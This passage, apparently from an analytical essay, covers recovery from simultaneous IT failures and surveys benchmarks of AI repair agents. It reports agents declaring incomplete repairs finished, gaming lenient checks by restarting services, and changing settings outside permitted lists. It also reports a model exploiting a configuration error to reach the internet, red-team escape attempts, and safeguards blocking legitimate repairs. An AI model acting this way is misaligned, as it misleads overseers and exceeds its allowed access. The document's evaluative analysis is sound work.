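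With triage, specialists repair the most urgent systems first. If 500 of the 5,000 victims are hospitals and utilities, all 500 can be working by day 30 while shops and offices wait. But specialists would need to know whom to help first, and a contractor may owe its fastest service to the client that pays most. Governments could agree on an order with the main contractors in advance and write it into their contracts.

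### When waiting becomes the catastrophe

Triage stops working when essential services alone fill the queue. If manual fallback can keep a service going for *F* days, where *F* is at least as long as one repair, the specialists can rescue about

*S* × *F* / (*k* × *t*)

essential organisations in time. With the earlier figures and a fallback that lasts 60 days, that is 4,000. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If all of them needed this kind of repair at once, the last would wait 90 days, or about 42 with a shared fix.

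The earlier estimate, based on ransomware attacks, was 5,000 extra deaths among 500,000 hospital patients. Suppose patients stay for a week on average and each new group faces the same extra risk. If the delay kept every hospital down for 90 days, about 13 groups would pass through, and there would be more than 60,000 extra deaths. This rough estimate may be too high, because staff would get better at working on paper and could admit fewer patients, or too low, because no hospital would have a working neighbour to take its patients.

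Simultaneous failures at many organisations could meet the definition of an unrecoverable catastrophe even if engineers eventually restored every record. For that to happen, nearly a whole essential sector would have to fail within a few weeks, and each repair would have to take specialists a month, with no quick shared fix. Neither CrowdStrike's outage nor NotPetya came close to that scale, and no known accident with a coding agent has spread beyond one organisation and its customers.

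The number of recovery specialists matters as much as the size of the failure and is easier to measure. Regulators could ask each recovery contractor how many specialists it has and how many it has promised to hospitals, water companies and banks. If a contractor has promised five times as many specialists as it has, those organisations have much less protection than their separate plans suggest.

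## Could AI agents do the repair work?

Organisations would have to queue for specialists if people did every repair, but coding agents could do some of the work. Nobody can train a database engineer during an outage, whereas a company can start another copy of a model in minutes, and the copy doesn't get tired or lose skills it seldom uses. If Replit's chief executive, Masad, is right that AI can solve the problems it creates, premise 4 of the recoverability argument (enough people and spare parts) becomes easier to meet.

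Agents are also quick and cheap. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and coding tool on 20 broken systems. The agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change. An attempt by the most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost $3.28 on average.

In the earlier example, 5,000 organisations needed specialists at once. If agents could repair 60% of them, the specialists could start on the other 2,000 immediately and finish the last repair on day 30 instead of day 75.

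### From alert to repair

Suppose someone sets the clinic booking app's pool of database connections too small, and many patients can't log in. A repair agent would have to:

1. Detect the failure among other, less important alerts.
2. Locate the cause, by following the refused connections back to the setting.
3. Choose a mitigation, such as restoring the old setting or restarting the app.
4. Apply it, using whatever permissions it has.
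5. Verify that patients can log in at normal traffic, and that the change survives a restart.
6. Undo the change if the service gets worse, and try something else.

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents around the last step. The team reverses an unsuccessful repair before trying another. If each attempt works 40% of the time, independently of the others, three attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success. The chance is lower if the agents keep returning to the same mistaken idea, and further attempts don't help if they can't tell that a repair has failed. In its first tests, with models from 2024, Stratus's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents.

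### How often do the repairs work?

Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even before any repair begins. In OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, models must identify the causes of 335 real failures from logs and other monitoring records. The best model solved about 11% at first, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), and strong models still solved well under half by November 2026, according to *DataTrace* (2026). *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own agent tends to settle on the first anomaly it detects and often leaves files unread.

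AIOpsLab and ITBench, also from 2025, test repairs on live systems, but their checks are lenient. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert has cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing the fault.

SREGym has 90 problems, 34 of them from those two benchmarks. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the problems, depending on the agent and model. They also repaired 22–62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. This supports the sceptic's case, since a rollback doesn't need a diagnosis either. However, the failure may recur if nobody finds its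 cause.

Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as disk faults. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 61% of the older problems but only 28% of the new ones. However, its score on the new problems rose to 49% when the researchers added unrelated minor faults, which should have made the work harder. The two scores on the new problems come from only 39 runs each, so the size of the drop from the older problems to the new ones is uncertain.

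The evidence for undo-and-retry is mixed too. With Sonnet 4.6, Stratus repaired 79% of all the problems and Claude Code repaired 76%. Clark and colleagues credit the undo mechanism for Stratus's lead, but with the added minor faults, Stratus fell to 61% while Claude Code stayed at 76%.

Incident-Arena is stricter and covers newer models. A repair passes only if the service stays healthy under traffic for three minutes, the change survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent stays within the task's limits. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 64% on one of its higher reasoning settings. The table shows the best model from each developer, with scores averaged over all of that model's reasoning settings.

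| Model | Developer | Successful repairs | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54% | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 31% | $1.97 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 26% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 26% | $1.49 |

Agents still failed in 41% of the attempts where they made every change in the reference solution. Some agents stopped before the service had recovered, and others spoiled a good repair with further changes. On tasks with several faults, 595 attempts made only part of the repair, and the agents declared 549 of those complete. An organisation would therefore need its own check that a service has recovered. It would also need tight permissions, because the agents changed a setting outside the permitted list in about 15% of all trials.

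Few of these benchmarks include human engineers, but DBA-Bench does. Fu and colleagues report that database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its test failures, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Companies already sell many repair agents, but there is little public data on how often they end real outages.

### Several faults at once

A large failure usually causes several problems at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a live test system for about 90 minutes and introduced around 60 faults, with about six active at a time. Some of the faults were code changes that had passed their automated tests, like the one behind the faulty appointment list in the clinic app.

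No AI agent repaired more than 2.3% of the faults in time. A rule-based program with no AI repaired 2.4% and came second in the overall score, which also gave credit for grouping alerts and finding causes. The winner grouped alerts with fixed rules and called a language model once per run. Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had acted. One method increased the disruption by half with Kimi K2.5 but slightly reduced it with GPT-5.6 Luna.

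These repair rates are probably too pessimistic for a real outage. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, the agents worked in bursts of under two minutes, and the researchers didn't test the strongest models. The effect of the number of faults is more informative. One simple agent fully handled about 17% of faults in runs with five faults, 7% in runs with ten, and none in the full run. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

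A company could give each fault its own agent, but it would then have to stop the agents from interfering with one another. For example, one agent might restart a database while another is checking it.

### The same fault in 5,000 places

The 60% in the opening example is an average over different faults. If 5,000 organisations have the *same* fault, agents built on one model may repair it at nearly all of them or at almost none. A 60% success rate could then mean a 60% chance that the agents clear nearly all of the queue and a 40% chance that they barely shorten it.

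The bad outcome is more likely if the repairing model shares the blind spot that caused the fault. An agent that calculates "one year from today" by adding one to the year may see nothing wrong with that line on rereading it. A crash report that names the line would help a lot, but the agent would have much less information if the fault produced no error.

Several agents miss the same kinds of fault. When Clark and colleagues simulated a failing disk, the agents blamed the application's code and none proposed checking the disk. The researchers also created overloads that continued after their trigger had gone, much like the restarts in Azure's Swedish outage, and no agent identified both of the interacting causes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding the causes of faults and identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure.

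None of these experiments compares how well a model repairs its own mistakes with how well it repairs another model's. Researchers could test this with the reported incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. Several models would make the mistakes, and each model would then try to repair all the results. If models did clearly worse on their own mistakes, organisations would have a strong reason to use a different model for repairs.

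### When the repairing model is unavailable

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 shows one way a failure could keep agents from helping with repairs. International Business Times Australia lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected companies, but the reported damage to their services was narrow. *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026) reports that the outage affected the connectors that link their AI services to Microsoft 365. An agent might have been running normally but unable to read a runbook stored there. Microsoft's own assistant was more seriously affected. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that users had difficulty loading Copilot Chat and getting responses.

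A model can also refuse to do repairs, because repairing a system may involve some of the same actions as breaking into one. In Incident-Arena, the model developers' cybersecurity safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate repairs. Retrying usually solved the problem, but engineers would be better off knowing about it before an emergency.

If agents caused the failure, many organisations would suspend them and lose their help with repairs. OpenAI took a similar step in September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models and its internal use of them with tools after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes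 the resumed activities as training and "internal use", so customers could apparently keep using the released models throughout.

Shorter suspensions could become routine. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, after an earlier two-week pause, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to show that a safety alert is false before they must stop the training run or evaluation. If a hospital applied the same rule to a repair agent, an unexplained alert could stop a database restoration halfway through, and such alerts are most common during an outage.

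After an 11-day suspension, agents could still save many of the 5,000 organisations from waiting until day 75, but they would be too late for a hospital that can't safely run on paper for 11 days.

A suspension also doesn't have to cover every use of agents. During its pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed before it resumed training. An organisation could similarly let suspended agents work on a sealed copy of its system and have people apply the repairs that succeed there.

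### Keeping a reserve

Organisations could keep a model from another developer ready to take over. Models in Incident-Arena failed in different ways, which is some evidence that this would help. The two GPT-6 models more often ran out of time, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7 more often changed things they shouldn't have. The benefit depends on how often two models fail on the same task. GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 46%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 19% of tasks. If Opus failed every task that Astra failed, both would fail on 41%, and Opus would add nothing as a backup to Astra.

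Earlier research on shared errors suggests the answer is somewhere in between. Having a second developer also doesn't help if the two services share a dependency, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's connectors did in November. If an accident made people distrust agents in general, they might suspend both models.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids some of these problems. Its developer can't withdraw a copy that a hospital already has, and the copy works without an internet connection. But open-weight models have been much less successful at repairs. GLM-5.3's success rate was about half of Astra's, though higher than those of Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3. In SREGym, Stratus repaired 40% of problems with the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and 79% with Sonnet 4.6. Incident-Arena's agents used models over the internet, so its results don't show how well a hospital could run a model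 on its own machines in an outage. Those machines would also have to be separate from the systems that failed.

Another option is to let agents read everything but change nothing without a person's approval. *AOI* (2026) describes an autonomous system that separates these roles similarly: one agent gathers evidence with read-only access, and another makes changes through a restricted channel. An organisation could require a person's approval before the second agent makes changes. IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches* describes ALICE, a team of agents that engineers can send to investigate an incident. In IBM's own tests on ITBench scenarios, adding agents that analyse code improved the identification of causes by a modest 10–25%.

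This arrangement still needs engineers, but it could let them finish each repair sooner. In the earlier example, specialists spent 24 of each repair's 30 days finding the cause and working out a fix. If agents halved that time, each repair would take 18 days, and the last of the 5,000 organisations would be working again by day 45 instead of day 75.

The saving would be smaller if engineers had to redo much of the diagnosis to check it. On Cloud-OpsBench, a benchmark Fu and colleagues cite, accuracy at naming the cause was 76%, but the score for supporting the answer with a complete chain of evidence was only 38%. In another study they cite, 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. The person approving a repair therefore has to check both the diagnosis and the proposed change, which requires understanding that staff may lose if agents do most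 of the work.
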